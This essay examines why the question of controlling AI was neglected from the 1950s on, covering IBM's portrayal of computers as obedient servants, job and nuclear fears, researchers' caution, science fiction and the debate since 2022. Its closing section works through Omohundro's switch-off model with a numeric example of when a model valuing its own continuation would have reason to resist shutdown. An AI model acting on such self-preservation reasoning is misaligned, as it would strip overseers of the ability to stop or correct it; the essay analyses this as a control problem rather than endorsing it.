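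John McCarthy partly supports this account. He had worked at IBM in the summer of 1955 and later advised it on a geometry program. In *An Interview with John McCarthy* (McCarthy and Aspray, 1989), he said that "there was a purge of artificial intelligence at IBM" in 1959, and that the company officially did no AI work until 1983. He blamed a philosopher who thought AI could never work. He also said IBM had "allegedly" decided that machines as smart as people were bad for its image. McCarthy was repeating what he had heard, and he advised his interviewer to ask others exactly what had happened.

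The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) mentions an internal IBM report from about 1960 that strongly opposed broad support for AI. But it also says IBM's work on checkers and chess continued, which is hard to reconcile with McCarthy's recollection that the purge wiped everything out. The Council based its history mostly on published accounts and interviews, so it may have drawn on some of the same memories as McCorduck.

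Samuel remembered IBM's disapproval starting earlier. In the early 1950s, he said, the company did not like an engineer "wasting company time playing checkers", so he did much of the work in his own time. Later, the crews testing new 704s let him use the machines from 11 at night until 7 in the morning, and once he kept four of them busy for most of the night. According to a timeline by the software company Stottler Henke, IBM's stock rose 15 points overnight in recognition of Samuel's program. The timeline is weak evidence about share prices, but if it is true, shareholders once welcomed a computer that played games.

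Archives provide better evidence of a campaign. The historian Charles Yood went through IBM's files in 2000 and found boxes of cartoons, magazine articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s about computers as a threat. According to Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, the industry responded with a full-scale public relations campaign that included testimony to Congress. Ensmenger says IBM began trying to reassure the public in the early 1950s. It also helped sponsor *Desk Set*, a 1957 romantic comedy in which Spencer Tracy installs a computer in Katharine Hepburn's reference library.

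There is good evidence that IBM tried to make computers seem harmless, and reasonable evidence that it cut back AI research around 1959. The evidence that shareholders were angry, and that IBM decided to promote the computer as a "quick moron", is much thinner. Minutes of the shareholders' meeting or written instructions to sales staff would help settle the matter.

IBM may have made the slogan much more popular, but it came from scientists. Hartree was using Lovelace's remark in 1949. Good recalled that when engineers were still building the first flexible electronic computers, people at symposia often said that a computer just follows its program, "except when it goes wrong". He thought this had been a useful way to explain the machines of the time to beginners. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation also recalled, in "Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines", that computer builders had rushed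 to deny that their machines could think. A bibliography reproduced by Ptak dates Armer's paper to 30 September 1960, two weeks after Samuel's reply to Wiener appeared in *Science*.

This rival explanation partly supports the claim that the thinking question caused the neglect. Newspapers called computers giant brains, which made customers anxious, and the industry answered that the machines were obedient and stupid. That answer also seemed to settle the control question, because a customer who heard that a computer does only what people tell it would conclude that it could not act against its owner's wishes. But this is wrong, since the housing program does what its manager tells it when it deletes complaints. The industry's answer made Wiener's warning sound foolish, whether or not the sales staff had heard of him.

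*Desk Set* shows how this could work. When a technician misspells Corfu as "Curfew", the library's computer malfunctions, and somebody fixes it with a bobby pin. In another scene, a computer fires the entire research staff, the head of the network and Tracy's character, who isn't on the payroll. The film treats this control failure as a joke, though it has serious consequences for many people. According to Ensmenger, the film's message is that computers make "useful but dimwitted servants, and unlikely masters".

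IBM might have needed a similar campaign even if nobody had called computers brains. Yood attributes workers' fears to many small things, such as having to explain their jobs to an efficiency expert before the company bought a computer. Those employees had reason to be nervous whether or not the machine could think. IBM also used films to tell people what role they would still have. Faktografia's *Machines Should Work, People Should Think* (2011) describes one that Jim Henson, creator of the Muppets, made to promote an early word processor as a way to free office workers from paperwork so that they could think.

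Samuel worked for IBM when he answered Wiener, so the company had an interest in what he wrote. But he still called computers "obedient servants" in 1983, long after he had left IBM, which suggests that he believed it.

### Worries that seemed more urgent

Good's 1962 essay in the collection *The Scientist Speculates* discussed a remote danger, machines that might design their successors. The next essay, on automation, by the AI researcher Oliver Selfridge, discussed a more familiar one, unemployment. Selfridge called it one of the century's pressing problems and suggested paying unemployed people so well that others would give up half their pay to have a job.

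Fear of unemployment was widespread, though computers eliminated fewer jobs than people expected. Yood cites a 1961 government study of 20 companies in which only nine of the 2,800 employees affected by large computers lost their jobs. He warns that this number is misleading, because some companies moved people to other departments and waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant.

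Nuclear war was a more serious competitor for attention. Hong's history of people and machines in the 1960s opens with a line from the invitation to the first Pugwash Conference, where scientists met in 1957 to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons: "Remember your humanity and forget the rest." Someone who followed that advice in 1962 would have had little time for Good's ultraintelligent machine, and by most standards that would have been a sensible choice rather than neglect.

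There is more evidence that concern about jobs displaced Wiener's warnings about control in the press than that the debate over thinking machines did. Newspapers and *Time* often presented him as a prophet of unemployment, and work was the largest topic in Cools and colleagues' study of later coverage. But other worries didn't always compete with concern about control. Wiener's best example of a badly chosen purpose came from nuclear war, and in the early 1960s magazines such as *Fortune* discussed unemployment and control together. Some of the best discussions of control date from those years, which suggests that concern about jobs did not simply displace it.

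Many people also saw computers as a way for some people to gain power over others. Surveys found this view among the public, and people inside companies held it too. Ensmenger writes that most resistance to computers came from managers, because the new systems affected their work most directly and gave power to the people who ran them. Yood found that senior executives were reluctant to hand their data to the young managers in charge of computing. These managers and executives worried about who would control the office, and had little reason to ask what would happen if the computer served nobody's purposes.

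### Researchers with reputations to protect

Professional caution would explain why the people who knew most about AI said so little about where it might lead, but it doesn't fit the 1960s. Haigh points out that AI had few commercial uses in its first decades, so researchers depended on convincing a handful of rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. They had good reason to make large claims, and did, but much less reason to warn those sponsors that success might be dangerous. Minsky, however, said he had warned the Pentagon.

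Caution is a more plausible explanation for the neglect after the field's embarrassments. In 1966, an American committee's report ended most US funding for machine translation. In 1969, J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories publicly attacked people who believed in general speech recognition, calling them mad scientists and "untrustworthy engineers". That November, Congress required military research to have a more direct military purpose. According to the National Research Council, some members of Congress questioned AI researchers' interest in chess and checkers. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill argued in a 1973 report against funding ambitious work on machine intelligence.

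There is little direct evidence that researchers kept quiet about the dangers of intelligent machines because they had seen colleagues punished for promising them, though it would have been prudent to do so. Historians and researchers disagree about how much Lighthill's report mattered, and one American AI researcher said "it didn't affect this country".

Academic incentives may have mattered as much as fear of ridicule. Samuel thought researchers had neglected machine learning partly because graduate students chose subjects that would earn them a degree quickly, and their professors were too busy teaching to continue their own projects. AI control would have been an even worse thesis topic, because a student in 1980 had no capable machine to experiment on and few professors could have supervised the work.

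The field's practical turn in the 1980s also made it less interesting to some of the people who wrote about it. *This Could Be Important* (McCorduck, 2019) describes McCorduck's visits to companies in 1987 for a book on expert systems. She wrote in her journal that they lacked "the plethora of grand ideas I'm used to", and that the stories were all basically alike. She then took a break from AI. If one of the field's best-known chroniclers was bored, newspaper editors are unlikely to have been eager for articles about its distant future.

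McCorduck also offers evidence for the original claim. She calls the argument over whether machines really think a "tired dispute", and says that philosophers spent AI's early decades on "mind games, parables and fables" to prove that AI wasn't thinking. In her account, most of them began to take AI's consequences seriously only around 2010. She had followed the field since 1960, so she was well placed to notice, but she was also a friend of its founders and had little patience with their critics.

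She reports that the people who keep the dispute going reply that machines that don't think like us may not share our values. This reasonably connects the question of whether machines think to the question of how to control them. She answers that people don't all share values either. That is true, but it makes control harder, because somebody still has to decide whose values a machine should serve.

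### Science fiction

Many people who heard about the control question before 2000 probably heard about it from fiction. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of stories about computers, describes one in which an artificial brain builds metal giants three hundred feet high to take over the world, but somebody destroys the brain before it succeeds. The survey quotes a critic who thought stories like Čapek's *R.U.R.* express a fear that people might create "a force which is too great" for them to control. It also notes that machines turning on people no longer seemed to be a major theme in these stories, perhaps because computers usually can't move freely.

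Fiction could introduce the public to part of the control question without asking whether machines can think, because a force can be too powerful to control even if it has no mind. But stories need a villain and an ending, and both can mislead. Giant robots encourage readers to look for malice, and a hero who destroys the brain in time makes stopping a machine look like a test of courage. Minsky's point about computers that people depended on too much to switch off would make a much less dramatic ending.

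Researchers also helped blur the line between fiction and forecast. The makers of *2001: A Space Odyssey* hired Minsky to get the details of HAL right, and Haigh describes HAL as one of many fictional versions of what AI researchers were promising. When the promises failed, HAL became another prediction that hadn't come true. Yet fiction also attracted people to the subject. Vinge wrote fiction, Good thought it was sometimes worth taking seriously, and even fewer people might have thought about control without it.

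Science fiction is a good explanation of why warnings sounded silly throughout the period, but a poor one for changes in attention, because it was present throughout. *R.U.R.* dates from about 1920, and Burck opened his *Fortune* article with Frankenstein's monster, an image that did not come from Turing. This weakens the association route as support for the original claim, since people could have dismissed Wiener as a writer of robot stories even if nobody had argued about whether computers think.

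### What has happened since 2022

The public has discussed both machine minds and control of AI more since 2022, which suggests that interest in the first does not crowd out interest in the second. Jones and Bergen found that programs now pass versions of the Turing test, and people argue about whether AI systems are conscious far more than they did when the systems could barely hold a conversation. Newspapers also discuss losing control of AI much more than they used to, and a book about it can get reviews that hardly mention consciousness.

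This is good evidence against a strong form of the competition route, in which more discussion of minds must mean less discussion of control. It also counts against the idea that science fiction or fear of unemployment was enough to keep the subject out of public debate, because both are still common. The clearest change is that machines became far more capable. People started to take the control question seriously without first agreeing on whether machines can think.

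But the comparison can't show that weak machines caused all the earlier neglect. Capability, money, the number of researchers and the space available for articles all grew together, so nobody can separate their effects from these few years alone. An online newspaper can publish as many articles about AI as its staff can write, whereas an editor in 1965 had a fixed number of pages and perhaps one reporter who understood computers. Articles about whether machines can think might therefore have displaced articles about control then but not now. When computers did jobs like printing electricity bills, people may also have found it easier to conclude that a machine without a mind posed no danger.

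Attention to control also began increasing before 2022. Fast and Horvitz found more of this attention in the *New York Times* after 2009, and McCorduck wrote in 2019 that AI was "on every editor's uneasy mind". This timing fits gradual improvement in machines better than any sudden change in the debate over whether machines can think.

People still discuss machine consciousness and AI safety together. In January 2026 the *Guardian* printed letters that raised both in reply to Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers to warn about losing control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, links the two more closely. TechSpot reported in December that he thinks training models to believe their own welfare matters will make them very hard to control.

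Omohundro's chess robot helps to show why this might happen. The robot had a reason to resist a switch-off when *pG* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of a switch-off, *G* is what the robot would lose from its goal, and *c* is the cost of resisting. Suppose that training also makes a model place a value *W* on continuing to run. It then has a reason to resist whenever

*p*(*G* + *W*) > *c*

A model may face a 50% chance of being switched off when the rest of its task is worth 1 point and resisting carries a 2-point penalty. If it has no concern for itself, it will let people switch it off, because resisting would gain it only half a point before the penalty. If it also values its continued running at 9 points, resisting would gain it 5 points, which is more than the penalty, so it has a reason to resist. The calculation is the same whether or not the model feels anything.

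Suleyman's conclusion depends on what kind of welfare the model learns to value. A model might learn to avoid distress and still be indifferent to whether it keeps running, in which case *W* would be zero. Researchers can test whether a particular kind of training produces this indifference. If a model were conscious, people might also have moral reasons to hesitate before switching it off, as Robert Epstein suggested in 1991. Those reasons would make control harder even if the model never resisted.

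Business Standard reported in October 2026 that Suleyman argues AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. If believing that machines lack minds makes people less worried about control, his view should reassure him. Instead, he worries that other people's belief in machine minds will lead them to build machines that are harder to stop.
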